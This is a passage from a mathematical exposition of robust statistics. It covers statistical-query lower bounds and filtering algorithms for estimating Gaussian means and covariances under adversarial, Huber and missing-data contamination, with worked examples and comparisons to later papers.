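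2. The sine lies between −1 and 1, so contamination changes its average by at most 2ε. Under P the average is therefore still close to Lε, up to a few ε. In one dimension we could stop here and simply query the sine. In d dimensions, that query would require knowing the direction of the mean, and there are exponentially many directions to try. Moments cover all directions at once, so we need a polynomial.

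3. Let h be the Taylor polynomial of sin(ωx) up to degree k − 1, plus the term (ωx)^k/k!. The Taylor error is at most (ωx)^k/k! in absolute value, and k is even. Hence h(x) lies between sin(ωx) and sin(ωx) + 2(ωx)^k/k! for every x.

4. Points that the adversary adds cannot lower the average of h by more than ε, however far out they lie, because h is never below −1. This is the purpose of the extra term.

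5. Points that the adversary removes come from the clean Gaussian. Even the most extreme ε of its mass lies mostly within a constant times √ln(1/ε) of the centre. There ωx is at most a small multiple of k, so (ωx)^k/k! is tiny. Removal therefore lowers the average of h by only O(ε).

6. Replacing the sine with h also changes the difference between the two clean Gaussians by only O(ε). So the average of h under P exceeds its average under N(0, 1) by at least Lε/4, if L is large enough.

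7. The coefficient of xᵗ in h is at most ωᵗ/t!. By the assumption on the moments, the t-th term contributes at most (ωδ/ε)ᵗ·ε/t² to the difference between the two averages. Since ωδ/ε = Lδ/μ ≤ 1/L, these contributions add up to less than 2ε, which contradicts step 6.

The square root of the logarithm enters in step 5. A Gaussian's most extreme ε of mass begins about √(2·ln(1/ε)) from its centre, and a Taylor polynomial needs a degree proportional to the length of the wave it has to approximate. At ε = 10⁻⁷, the upper tail of mass ε begins at 5.2. For a wave with ω = 1, the bound on the Taylor error at that point is 4 for k = 10 and first drops below 1 at k = 12.

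### Testing whether the mean is zero

The lemma leads directly to a test of whether data are clean samples from N(0, I) or come from a corrupted Gaussian at distance δ. Diakonikolas and colleagues first query the median of each coordinate to exclude large shifts. They then ignore points beyond a large radius and query the average of every product of up to k coordinates. The test rejects N(0, I) if any average is too far from its value under N(0, I).

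This works because, if μ is far from 0, the lemma guarantees that the data projected onto the line through 0 and μ have a wrong moment of some order t ≤ k. That moment is a weighted sum of averages of products of t coordinates, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most d^(t/2). At least one of the averages must therefore be wrong by at least d^(−t/2) times the error in the moment. The test makes O(d^k) queries, with a tolerance of about ε·(d·log²(d/ε))^(−k).

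A wrong moment is harder for an estimator to interpret, because it may come from a shift in the mean or from a few bad points that the adversary placed far out. The algorithm has to remove the bad points before it can learn anything from the moments.

### Filtering on higher moments

The estimator first runs the ordinary filter and moves the origin to the resulting estimate, so that μ is within O(ε√log(1/ε)) of 0. It discards points farther than √(2d·log(1/ε)) from the new origin. Then it repeatedly measures higher moments and removes outliers.

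It measures these moments with Hermite polynomials, whose averages under N(0, I) are zero. For each t up to k = 2⌈√ln(1/ε)⌉, it forms an array T_t with dᵗ entries, one for each ordered choice of t coordinates. Each entry is the average over the data of the corresponding product of Hermite polynomials, suitably scaled. The norm ‖T_t‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Weighting the scaled products by the entries of T_t/‖T_t‖ and adding them gives a polynomial h of degree t whose mean square under N(0, I) is 1 and whose average over the data is ‖T_t‖. No other weights with the same sum of squares give a larger average.

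When t = 2 and the data have excess variance along a single direction v, h(x) is ((v·x)² − 1)/√2. Deleting points with large |h| then removes points far out along v, as the ordinary filter does. For t = 3, h can pick out a direction in which the data are skewed, even if their variance is exactly 1.

Each round of the loop has four steps.

1. Find the smallest t for which ‖T_t‖ exceeds ε·(c·log(1/ε))^(t/2), where c is a suitable constant. If there is none, leave the loop.
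2. Form the polynomial h.
3. Search for a threshold s such that the share of the data with |h(x)| ≥ s + 1 is at least 3·exp(2 − (c′s)^(2/t)), plus a small correction of order ε/d^(2t). Here c′ is another constant.
4. Delete those points and measure the arrays again.

The threshold in step 1 is the largest average that removing points can produce. Under the clean Gaussian, a polynomial of degree t and mean square 1 exceeds s with probability about exp(−s^(2/t)), ignoring constants. The polynomial's values on the most extreme ε of the mass are therefore around log(1/ε)^(t/2), and removing that mass changes the average by about ε·log(1/ε)^(t/2). The clean Gaussian contributes even less, since its mean is already close to 0. Any larger average must come from added points with unusually large values of |h|, so a threshold s for step 3 exists.

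The data has at least three times as much mass beyond that threshold as the clean Gaussian can put there. Each deletion therefore removes at least about twice as much bad mass as good. It also reduces the remaining corruption by at least order ε/d^(2t), so the loop ends after O(d^(2k)) rounds. Together, the deletions remove only O(ε) of the data. The algorithm is still SQ because, as with the ordinary filter, averages over the surviving data are ratios of two queries.

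### Brute force in the remaining subspace

The loop's exit condition does not guarantee that the lemma applies. For accuracy O(ε), the average of each normalised Hermite polynomial along a line must be within O(ε) of zero, but the loop can end with an array as large as ε·(c·log(1/ε))^(t/2). An adversary can cause discrepancies of that size just by removing points, and no filter can restore the removed points.

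However, such discrepancies can occur in only a few directions. We can reshape T_t into a matrix with d rows and d^(t−1) columns. The squares of its singular values add up to ‖T_t‖², which is at most ε²·(c·log(1/ε))ᵗ after the loop, so at most (c·log(1/ε))ᵗ singular values exceed ε. Let V be the span of the corresponding left singular vectors for all t up to k. Its dimension is O(log(1/ε))^k, regardless of d.

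Along any line perpendicular to V, the first k Hermite averages are all within O(ε) of zero. The ordinary moments then satisfy the lemma's conditions, so the part of μ perpendicular to V has length O(ε). The algorithm can therefore estimate that part as 0.

Inside V, the algorithm uses the slow method of taking medians along a net of directions. Bisection finds each median with O(log log(1/ε)) queries of tolerance ε/2, because the ordinary filter has already narrowed the search to an interval of length O(ε√log(1/ε)). The linear program then combines the medians into the estimate of μ.

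### The full cost

The number of queries and the running time are both at most

d^O(√log(1/ε)) + 2^(log(1/ε)^O(√log(1/ε))).

The first term comes from measuring and filtering the moments, and the second from the brute-force search in V. The tolerance is ε/(d·ln(1/ε))^O(√log(1/ε)). If the algorithm uses samples instead of an oracle, it needs (d·log(1/ε))^O(√log(1/ε))/ε² samples.

In their introduction, Diakonikolas and colleagues give the complexity as d^O(√log(1/ε)), with a constant that may depend on ε. That constant includes the second term, which grows faster than any quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. The algorithm nearly meets the lower bound when ε is fixed and d grows. If both change together, the second term can dominate unless d is extremely large.

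The table shows the size of the main quantities, with the constant in the bound on the dimension of V set to 1.

| ε | Fourth root of ln(1/ε) | k | Entries in the largest array for d = 100 | Bound on the dimension of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.5 | 6 | 10¹² | 9,500 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.6 | 6 | 10¹² | 109,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 | 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹² |
| 10⁻³⁵ | 3.0 | 18 | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³⁴ |

V cannot have more than d dimensions, so the last column matters only when d is larger than the number in it. At ε = 10⁻³ and d below about 100,000, the analysis doesn't guarantee a saving over a brute-force search of the whole space. V may be far smaller on actual data. For example, if the adversary works along a single direction, V needs to contain little else. The algorithm shows that the lower bound has roughly the right form, but it would be a poor choice for a real data set because the ordinary filter is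 only a small factor worse.

### The gap between the exponents

To compare the two results at an intermediate error δ, let ρ = ε√log(1/ε)/δ, the factor by which δ improves on the filter's error. The moment test takes time d^O(ρ). The lower bound allows m of order √ρ, so it gives d^Ω(√ρ). Both bounds apply to the number of queries or the inverse of the tolerance.

| Target error | Exponent in the lower bound | Exponent of the algorithm |
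|---|---|---|
| ε√log(1/ε) | constant | constant |
| ε·log^(1/4)(1/ε) | log^(1/8)(1/ε) | log^(1/4)(1/ε) |
| ε | log^(1/4)(1/ε) | log^(1/2)(1/ε) |

Diakonikolas and colleagues state the upper exponent at intermediate errors only for testing. Their theorem for estimating the mean covers error O(ε). The comparison is still fair because the lower bound also applies to distinguishing N(0, I) from an unknown P_v.

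The lower bound is probably the loose one. The square root in its exponent comes from the factor m² in the bound on the corruption. The sharper factor m^(3/2) found earlier raises the exponent from √ρ to ρ^(2/3), which is log^(1/3)(1/ε) at error O(ε).

The exact corruptions for m = 1, 3 and 5 are further evidence of this, since for large C they grow roughly in proportion to m. If this growth continues for larger m, up to a logarithmic factor, the adversary can match about ρ moments instead of √ρ, and the two exponents would then agree up to a logarithmic factor. These three values and the heuristic about blurring make a much faster SQ algorithm seem unlikely, though they don't prove that none exists.

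Later work has mostly extended the lower bound to new settings, and the gap between the exponents appears to remain open. Diakonikolas, Kane and Sun (2022) show in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Discrete Product Distributions* that efficient SQ algorithms also cannot learn the mean of a vector of independent binary coordinates to within o(ε√log(1/ε)).

Neither of the later sum-of-squares results crosses the barrier. The error bound of Kothari and colleagues holds only up to logarithmic factors. In 2024, Chen and colleagues cited the 2017 theorem as an example of how the choice of corruption model can create a trade-off between statistical and computational efficiency. Their result for Gaussians concerns contamination close to one half, where even the best possible error grows without limit. Their algorithm achieves error of the optimal order, √log(1/(1−2ε)), in time quasi-polynomial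 in 1/(1−2ε), but it does not reduce the computation needed to achieve error O(ε) when ε is small.

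## Why the bound needs data to be removed as well as added

The lower bound assumes an adversary who can both remove clean data and add false data. An adversary who can do only one of these cannot hide a shift much larger than ε from an algorithm that checks the mean and the variance. No equivalent of the hard distribution A then exists, and a polynomial-time algorithm achieves error O(ε).

### Two moments are enough when data are only added

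Under Huber contamination, the data along any one direction follow (1−ε)·N(μ, 1) + ε·N for some noise distribution N. Suppose the adversary chooses N so that the data have mean 0 and variance 1. Let b be the mean of the noise and q its mean square.

1. The average square of the data is (1−ε)(1 + μ²) + εq, and it must equal 1. Hence q = 1 − (1−ε)μ²/ε, which is at most 1.
2. The square of a mean is never larger than the average square, so b² ≤ q ≤ 1.
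3. The data have mean 0, so (1−ε)μ = −εb. Therefore |μ| ≤ ε/(1−ε).

For ε = 0.01 the hidden shift is at most 0.0101. Keeping the μ² term in step 1 lowers the limit slightly, to ε/√(1−ε). The adversary reaches this limit by placing all the noise at −√(1−ε), about one standard deviation from the centre.

The generic lower bound therefore gives no useful result under Huber contamination. If A matches only the mean, the shift can be any size, but the variance along v changes, so v can be found from the covariance matrix. If A matches the first two moments, the shift is at most about ε, which adds nothing to the fact that no estimator can guarantee an error below 1.25ε in this model.

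The polynomial construction breaks down under Huber contamination, which cannot reduce the density anywhere by more than a fraction ε. For δ = 10⁻¹² and m = 1, the corruption ε is 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, but at the right-hand edge of the interval the polynomial removes a fraction of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the Gaussian's density, which is a million times more than Huber contamination allows.

The same steps work if the variance is 1 + λ instead of 1, and they give

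|μ| ≤ (ε/(1−ε))·√(1 + λ/ε).

The ordinary filter stops when λ is of order ε·log(1/ε), which gives the familiar error of order ε√log(1/ε). If λ is of order ε, the error is O(ε). To reach O(ε) error under Huber contamination, an algorithm therefore only has to reduce the excess variance by a further factor of log(1/ε), or find another way to handle the directions where it cannot.

### How removal changes the calculation

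Removal alone is no more powerful than addition alone. Suppose the adversary deletes a fraction ε of N(μ, 1) and the remaining data have mean 0 and variance 1. The original Gaussian is then a mixture of the remaining data, with weight 1−ε, and the deleted data, with weight ε. The deleted data therefore have mean μ/ε and mean square 1 + μ²/ε. The square of the mean cannot exceed the mean square, so |μ| is again at most ε/√(1−ε).

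An adversary who can both remove and add data can shift the mean much more than one who can only add it, as the earlier reflected-tail example showed. The top one per cent of N(μ, 1) lies 2.67 above μ on average, and its average squared distance from μ is 7.2. The adversary can move this mass to a point √7.2 ≈ 2.68 below μ without changing the average squared distance. That shifts the mean by 0.053, compared with 0.010 when the adversary only adds one per cent.

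Half of this shift comes from the deletion. The other half comes from the added points, which can lie 2.68 standard deviations from the mean instead of one because the deletion removes variance that they can replace. The advantage of combining deletion and addition grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the same swap moves the mean by 9.9ε, while addition or deletion alone can still hide a shift of only about 1.0ε.

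Diakonikolas and colleagues give the interplay between removing and adding data as the intuitive reason for their lower bound. The swap leaves the data skewed, whereas the polynomial correction also matches higher moments but allows only a smaller shift.

### Filtering along many directions at once

The two-moment argument alone does not give a fast algorithm, because the ordinary filter, which works along one direction at a time, cannot reduce the excess variance to order ε.

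In their 2017 paper on add-only contamination, Diakonikolas and colleagues solve this by examining about log(1/ε) perpendicular directions at once. Suppose each bad point lies two standard deviations from the mean, on a random side, in each of 20 such directions. In any one direction the point looks ordinary, because 4.6 per cent of clean points lie farther out. But its squared distance from the mean across all 20 directions is 80, whereas clean points average 20 and only about four in a billion exceed 80.

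The algorithm has a constant β that trades running time for accuracy, and it works as follows.

1. Run the ordinary filter to get an estimate within O(ε√log(1/ε)) of the mean.
2. Compute the covariance matrix and collect the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed 1 + ε/β.
3. If there are at least k of them, where k is a large constant times β·log(1/ε), choose k. Estimate the mean within their span by exhaustive search, and compute each point's squared distance from this estimate within the span. Find a threshold beyond which there are far more points than a clean Gaussian would produce, delete those points and return to step 2.
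4. If there are fewer than k, estimate the mean within their span by exhaustive search and use the ordinary average in the perpendicular directions.

A suitable threshold exists in step 3 because the excess variances add up. Over k directions, they raise the average squared distance by at least kε/β, which is a large constant times ε·log(1/ε). Only a fraction ε of the points are bad, so their squared distances must exceed the expected value by a large constant times log(1/ε) on average. By the Hanson–Wright inequality, a standard tail bound, the fraction of clean points with such an excess is at most a power of ε.

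In step 4, every direction perpendicular to the span has excess variance at most ε/β, so the two-moment argument applies and the average is accurate to O(ε). The exhaustive search takes medians along a net of directions. Its running time is exponential in the dimension of the span, which is only of order log(1/ε), so it is a fixed power of 1/ε.

The algorithm also has to limit how many clean points it deletes. If it deleted a share ε of them, the remaining data would have had points removed as well as added, and error O(ε) would again be unachievable. The analysis therefore tracks the share of bad points that remain plus φ·log(1/φ), where φ is the share of clean points deleted. This total starts at ε and each deletion must reduce it, so the algorithm never deletes more than about ε/log(1/ε) of the clean data.

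By this accounting, the algorithm's guarantee still holds when an adversary removes data, as long as the removals and additions keep the same total at or below ε. For small ε, the lower bound must therefore rely on removing more than order ε/log(1/ε) of the clean data. The guarantee holds even if the adversary inspects the clean samples before choosing the bad ones, so the difficulty in the total-variation problem comes from deletion rather than inspection.

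### The constant in the error

Diakonikolas and colleagues state an error close to ε/√2 in total variation distance and prove that no estimator can achieve an error below about ε/2. These correspond to errors of √π·ε ≈ 1.77ε and √(π/2)·ε ≈ 1.25ε in the mean.

The upper figure comes from the exhaustive search. Each median is within √(π/2)·ε of the true mean along its direction, which confines the mean to a slab. The slabs intersect in a convex body whose diameter is at most about 2√(π/2)·ε. By Jung's theorem (1901), a ball whose radius is the diameter divided by √2 covers any such body, in any dimension. The centre of this ball is the estimate. Combining the one-dimensional answers into one vector therefore increases the error bound by a factor of √2.

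The lower figure comes from two Gaussians whose means are 2.5ε apart. Taking the larger of their densities at every point, and rescaling to total mass 1, gives a distribution that can be produced by adding noise to either Gaussian. This distribution has variance about 1 + ε, so it does not contradict the tighter limit for data with variance exactly 1.

The constant 1/√2 needs a correction. For the perpendicular directions in step 4, the published proof allows an error of only ε/√β, which vanishes as β grows. But noise at a single point one standard deviation from the mean shifts the average by ε without raising the variance. With this shift included, the argument gives an error of √(π + 1)·ε ≈ 2.04ε, or 0.81ε in total variation. The error is still of order ε.

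The result separates the two kinds of contamination computationally, since no polynomial-time SQ algorithm reaches error O(ε) in the total-variation problem.

### Faster algorithms, regression and unknown covariance

The 2017 analysis uses about d⁶/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is 10¹⁰ times the necessary number when d = 100. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) reduce this to about d/ε² in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*. For any constant c > 0, their algorithm achieves an error of O(ε/c) in time about nd + 1/ε^(2+c), again up to logarithmic factors. Reading the n samples already takes time nd.

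The algorithm saves time by choosing directions of large variance at random instead of computing eigenvectors exactly. To get a direction, it repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the excess covariance matrix, which stretches the vector towards the dominant eigenvectors. If only a few eigenvalues dominate, this produces almost the same direction every time, but the filter needs many perpendicular directions. In that case the algorithm sets one dominant eigenvector aside and continues in the space perpendicular to it. At the end it estimates the mean separately in the few directions it has set aside.

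The 2023 paper also gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with optimal error for linear regression under Huber contamination. The data are pairs (x, y), where x is standard Gaussian and y is a linear function of x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If we keep only points with y near some fixed value, the clean x's among them are nearly Gaussian with a mean proportional to the unknown coefficients. A robust mean estimator therefore recovers the coefficients to within O(σε). Earlier polynomial-time methods had an extra factor of at least √log(1/ε) in their error.

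If the mean has only k nonzero coordinates, fewer samples suffice. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) reaches error O(ε) with about k²/ε² samples, up to powers of log(d/ε), by adapting the multi-directional filter to sparse vectors.

When the covariance is also unknown, the 2017 algorithm for the add-only setting still achieves error O(ε) with polynomially many samples, but its running time contains a factor of (1/ε)^O(log⁴(1/ε)), which is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, log⁴(1/ε) is about 450.

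The slowdown occurs because an error in the covariance changes the averages of quadratic polynomials, so the filter has to examine the squares of such polynomials, which have degree four. These squares have heavier tails on clean data than squared distances do, and the filter must combine more of them to detect the bad points. Diakonikolas and colleagues argue that their approach needs an exhaustive search in at least order log²(1/ε) dimensions, which takes quasi-polynomial time. Diakonikolas and colleagues still cited this running time for unknown covariance in 2023.

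### When the adversary can only hide data

Realizable contamination is the missing-data model from earlier sections, in which the adversary can only hide points. The algorithm learns that a point is missing but not its value. The adversary hides each point with probability at most ε, which may depend on the point's value, so the density of visible points at x is between 1−ε and 1 times the true density, before rescaling.

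The error can go to zero in this model because the adversary cannot disguise the tails. The density of N(δ, 1) divided by that of N(0, 1) is exp(δx − δ²/2), which becomes arbitrarily large or small far from the centre. By hiding points the adversary can change this ratio by a factor of at most 1/(1−ε). Let

L = log(1 + ε/(1−ε)) = log(1/(1−ε)),

which is close to ε when ε is small. The adversary can disguise the shift δ only up to a distance of order L/δ from the centre. Beyond that, the tails reveal the true mean.

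But few points lie in those tails. For ε = 0.2, the distance L/δ is 2.2 when δ = 0.1, and 1.3 per cent of a Gaussian lies above it. The fraction falls to four in a million for δ = 0.05 and to about 10⁻¹¹⁰ for δ = 0.01. Arbitrarily small error is therefore possible in principle, but the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical.

The restriction to hiding data matters most when contamination is heavy. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) contrasts this model, called realizable contamination, with arbitrary contamination, in which the contaminated share of the data may come from a different distribution. The best guaranteed error under arbitrary contamination becomes infinite once half the data are contaminated, whereas under realizable contamination it can still go to zero with more samples, even as the contaminated share tends to one.

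Two papers from 2026 study what efficient algorithms can do. In *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026) show that for fixed ε, reaching error ρ requires roughly d·e^(1/ρ²) samples, and that a slow algorithm achieves this. The efficient algorithms they consider, including SQ algorithms, need roughly d^(1/ρ²) samples, so the exponent 1/ρ² applies to the dimension d instead of the constant e.

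Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a similar SQ lower bound that also tracks ε. Let

γ = (1/δ)·log(1 + (ε/2)/(1 − ε/2)),

and let m be a small constant times γ²/log γ. If δ is below a small multiple of ε and d ≥ (m·log d)², every SQ algorithm that distinguishes mean 0 from a mean of length δ needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance finer than d^(−m/16). In terms of L, the tolerance is about d^(−(L/δ)²), up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. Halving the target error roughly quadruples the exponent.

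The proof applies the hidden-direction method to the distribution A already described for missing data, which is Gaussian over a long interval except for a tiny polynomial correction. The adversary produces A by hiding a fraction ε/2 of all the data. When the true mean is 0, it hides the same fraction at random, so the number of missing points doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

This bound concerns errors smaller than ε, so it is consistent with the two-moment limit for deletion. An adversary who only deletes data can match many moments when hiding a shift of ε/10, but cannot match even two when the shift is several times ε. Existing robust algorithms are fast for errors well above ε.

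### A nearly matching algorithm for missing data

The efficient algorithm uses high moments instead of the tails. Most of the k-th moment of a Gaussian comes from points at a distance of about √k. A shift of δ multiplies the density at that distance by about exp(δ√k) on the side it moves toward. For even k, hiding points can reduce the average of xᵏ to no less than 1−ε times its original value. For small ε, once k is a large enough constant times (L/δ)², the shift raises the moment by more than hiding can lower it. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the k-th moment of the visible data must then exceed that of N(0, 1) by more than ε.

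Their algorithm works like the moment-based estimator for total-variation contamination, but it has no false points to filter out. It searches exhaustively only in the span V of the directions where the Hermite averages up to order k are large, and the part of the mean perpendicular to V has length at most δ/2. The algorithm also needs a rough estimate of the mean to serve as the origin. Standard robust estimators fail if ε may exceed 1/2, so it first produces a list of candidates, at least one of which is good. It then chooses one by comparing them in pairs, using a one-dimensional estimate along the line through each pair.

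The algorithm needs (kd)^O(k)/ε² samples, where k now denotes (L/δ)². This matches the lower bound's dependence on d, up to constants and a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The running time is polynomial in n and d, apart from a factor of exp(e^Õ(k)/ε²) that comes from the search inside V. This factor is independent of d but enormous even for moderate k. Verchand and colleagues avoid the search with a sum-of-squares algorithm, which uses roughly d^(1/ρ²) samples when ε is a small enough constant.

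They find a parallel gap for estimating a covariance matrix. To estimate the variance in every direction to within a relative error of ρ, efficient algorithms need roughly d^(1/ρ) samples, while about d·e^(1/ρ) are enough without limits on computation. But linear regression shows no such gap, even if the chance that a pair (x, y) goes missing depends on both x and y. Minimising a simple convex function nearly achieves the best possible error in polynomial time, and for small constant ε its error is within a factor of order log log(n/d) of the best. One plausible reason is that the informative tail is in the distribution of the residual, the difference between y and its prediction. The residual is a single number for any candidate solution, so the algorithm does not have to search for a hidden direction.

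These results depend on the rule that no value can disappear completely. In truncation, a related model, the adversary may hide every point outside some region, including both tails. An algorithm must then rely on the middle of the distribution, which is the part that realizable contamination can disguise. According to the survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), for most other problems in which a point's value affects whether it goes missing, it is still unknown what the optimal error is and whether polynomial-time algorithms exist.

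## Lower bounds for the covariance, and for the number of samples

The theorem about the mean assumes that the covariance is the identity. Diakonikolas and colleagues also consider the case where the mean is zero and the algorithm must estimate the covariance matrix Σ. An adversary can hide an error in the variance much as it hides a shift in the mean, and this again gives a lower bound on running time. The same paper also uses distributions that match only one or three moments. These give a minimum number of samples that a fast algorithm needs, and in one case that any algorithm needs, but they don't rule out fast algorithms.

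### Errors in spectral norm

The variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix M is the largest value of |vᵀMv| over all unit vectors v, so the spectral error of an estimate of Σ is its largest error in the variance along any direction.

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is at least as large as the spectral norm and can be √d times as large. In 10,000 dimensions, an estimate that is off by 0.001 in every direction has spectral error 0.001 and Frobenius error 0.1. When Σ is close to the identity, the total variation distance between the true Gaussian and the estimated one is of the same order as the Frobenius error, so an algorithm that learns the distribution accurately also has small spectral error. A lower bound in spectral norm is therefore stronger, because it also applies to algorithms that achieve only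 small spectral error.

Slow algorithms reach spectral error O(ε) with about d/ε² samples. The covariance version of the 2016 filter has error O(ε·log(1/ε)) in a rescaled Frobenius norm, and hence also in spectral norm. The extra factor here is a full logarithm because variances depend on squared distances. Suppose ε = 0.01 and an adversary takes the 1% of a standard Gaussian that lies farthest from the centre along some direction and moves it to the centre. The variance in that direction falls from 1 to 0.916, an error of more than 8ε, and there are no distant points for the filter to delete.

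### Hiding an error in the variance

Let the true distribution along v be N(0, (1−δ)²), whose variance is about 1 − 2δ. Its odd moments are zero, like those of N(0, 1), but its even moments are smaller. As in the lower bound for the mean, the adversary makes up the difference by adding a polynomial p on an interval [−C, C], where C is of order √log(1/δ). Only even powers are needed in p.

For m = 2, and ignoring terms of order δ², the polynomial is

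p(x) = (15δ/(4C³))·(3x²/C² − 1).

The integral of p(x) over the interval is zero, and the integral of x²·p(x) is (15δ/4)·(6/5 − 2/3) = 2δ, which is the missing variance. The third moment also matches, by symmetry. The adversary moves mass from the middle of the interval toward the ends.

The total variation distance between A and N(0, (1−δ)²) is then 5δ/(√3·C²), or about 2.9δ/C². The distance from N(0, 1) to N(0, (1−δ)²) is 0.48δ. The distance for A falls in proportion to 1/C², rather than 1/C as it did for the mean, because moving mass a distance C changes the variance by order C². With δ = 10⁻¹² and C = √ln(1/δ), it is 0.10δ.

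For general m, the formal proposition gives a distance of

O(δm⁴/log(1/δ)),

provided that m is below a small multiple of log^(1/4)(1/δ). (The paper's introduction mentions order log(1/ε) matched moments, which the proof does not support.) Setting this distance equal to ε gives a δ of order ε·log(1/ε)/m⁴.

We also need different directions to have different solutions. The true covariance for direction v is about I − 2δvvᵀ. For two nearly perpendicular directions, these matrices are almost 2δ apart in spectral norm, so no estimate can be much closer than δ to both. The argument cannot extend to errors above δ, because (1−δ)I is within about δ of every matrix in the family.

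The resulting theorem limits running time. Suppose d is at least of order log²(1/ε). Then every SQ algorithm whose spectral error is at most a small constant times ε·log(1/ε)/m⁴ needs either

- at least 2^(d^(2/15)) queries, which is at least d^m, or
- a query with tolerance finer than O(d)^(−m/6).

For error O(ε), we can take m of order log^(1/4)(1/ε), so the complexity is d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)), which has the same form as for the mean. As with the mean, it follows that no polynomial-time SQ algorithm can achieve an error of smaller order than the filter's, which is ε·log(1/ε) here. The bound requires total-variation contamination. If the adversary can only add data, the quasi-polynomial algorithm from the previous section achieves error O(ε).

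The factor m⁴ is probably larger than necessary. When C is large, the distance is about 2.9δ/C² for m = 2 and 10.5δ/C² for m = 4. It grows by a factor of 3.6, while m⁴ grows by a factor of 16. If the distance keeps growing roughly like m², an adversary can match about √log(1/ε) moments at error O(ε), but two values of m are weak evidence for that growth rate.

### What a fixed number of moments can show

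The bounds so far rule out polynomial running time by letting m grow. With m fixed, the generic bound is about d^((m+1)/2) samples per query, which is only polynomial in d, so a fast algorithm may well exist. But this can still be more samples than a slow algorithm needs. For m = 3, an efficient SQ algorithm needs nearly d² samples, even if d samples are enough for a slow one.

These results concern errors much larger than ε and hold under Huber contamination, where the adversary can only add data. This adversary can match the mean whatever the size of the shift, and it can match three moments to hide a variance that is wrong by a constant factor.

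### The covariance up to a factor of two

Estimating the variance in every direction to within only a factor of two requires about d samples of clean data. About d samples are also enough under Huber contamination with a small ε, if running time doesn't matter. The polynomial-time algorithms available in 2017 used about d² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

Diakonikolas and colleagues show that efficient SQ algorithms cannot do much better. Their distribution A is a mixture of three Gaussians. For ε = 0.04 it consists of

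- 96 per cent clean data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/6,
- 2 per cent noise from a Gaussian with mean √20 ≈ 4.47 and variance 1,
- 2 per cent noise from a Gaussian with mean −√20 and variance 1.

The mean and the third moment are zero by symmetry. The second moment is 0.96/6 + 0.04·(20 + 1) = 0.16 + 0.84 = 1, so the first three moments match those of N(0, 1). For other small ε, the clean part has variance (1/5 − ε)/(1 − ε) and the noise has means ±√(4/(5ε)), so the second moment is still (1/5 − ε) + ε·(4/(5ε) + 1) = 1.

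The covariance matrix of the data is the identity, although the true variance along the hidden direction v is only 1/6. A correct estimate must put the variance along v at 1/3 or less. If the hidden direction is instead some v′ nearly perpendicular to v, the true variance along v is close to 1. A correct estimate must then put it at about 1/2 or more, so no matrix is correct in both cases.

The fourth moment of the data is 0.96·3/36 + 0.04·(400 + 120 + 3) = 21, compared with 3 for N(0, 1), so the noise can be detected from it. No other choice of noise would bring it down to 3. To raise the variance from 1/6 to 1, the noise must have a mean square of at least (5/6)/ε. The mean fourth power of the noise is at least the square of its mean square, so the fourth moment of the data is at least (25/36)/ε, which exceeds 3 whenever ε is below 0.23. An adversary with a small ε can therefore match three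 moments but not four, and this method cannot prove a bound above order d².

By the formal theorem, for any constant c below 1/6, an SQ algorithm needs either 2^Ω(d^(c/3)) queries or a tolerance that takes about d^(2−5c) samples to simulate. The loss of 5c in the exponent comes partly from the chi-squared divergence of A, which is very large because the noise is distant (about 390,000 in the example). Keeping this divergence below d^c requires ε to be at least about 1/(c·ln d). The printed theorem has this condition the wrong way round, as ε ≤ c/ln d.

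The exact sum from the correlation lemma is much less sensitive to distant noise. In the example, the squared fourth-order coefficient is a₄² = (21 − 3)²/24 = 13.5, so two directions with the typical overlap 1/√d have a correlation of about 13.5/d². For d = 10,000, answering a query at the matching tolerance takes about 7 million samples.

This calculation also shows how the number of samples depends on ε. Halving ε roughly doubles the excess fourth moment, because the noise has to lie farther out. That quadruples the correlation and cuts the number of samples to a quarter. Efficient algorithms should therefore need about ε²d² samples, which falls to order d, as with clean data, when ε is near 1/√d.

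Later work supports this with both an algorithm and lower bounds. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates every variance to within ten per cent from about ε²d² + d samples, apart from arbitrarily small powers of d. Earlier fast algorithms needed about εd². For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.04, the two expressions are 170,000 and 4 million, ignoring constants. The paper also uses a more general version of the three-Gaussian mixture to show that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data fail with many fewer than ε²d² samples. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound of nearly d² samples for a family of sum-of-squares algorithms at constant ε, and a counterpart of the bound for spectral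 error ε·log(1/ε)/m⁴.

### Estimating a sparse mean

A vector is k-sparse if at most k of its d coordinates are nonzero. If the mean of a Gaussian is k-sparse and k is much smaller than √d, we can estimate the mean to a fixed accuracy from about k·log d clean samples by averaging them and setting the small coordinates of the average to zero. With a small fraction of corrupted data, slow algorithms still need only about k·log d samples, but the known fast ones use about k²·log d. For k = 100 and d = 100,000, k·ln d is about 1,150 and k² is 10,000.

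To show that efficient SQ algorithms need nearly k² samples, it is enough to match the mean. Let

A = (1−ε)·N(δ, 1) + ε·N(−(1−ε)δ/ε, 1).

The clean part contributes (1−ε)δ to the mean and the noise contributes −(1−ε)δ, so the mean is zero. The variance is too large by (1−ε)δ²/ε, so we could find v if we had enough data to estimate the whole covariance matrix.

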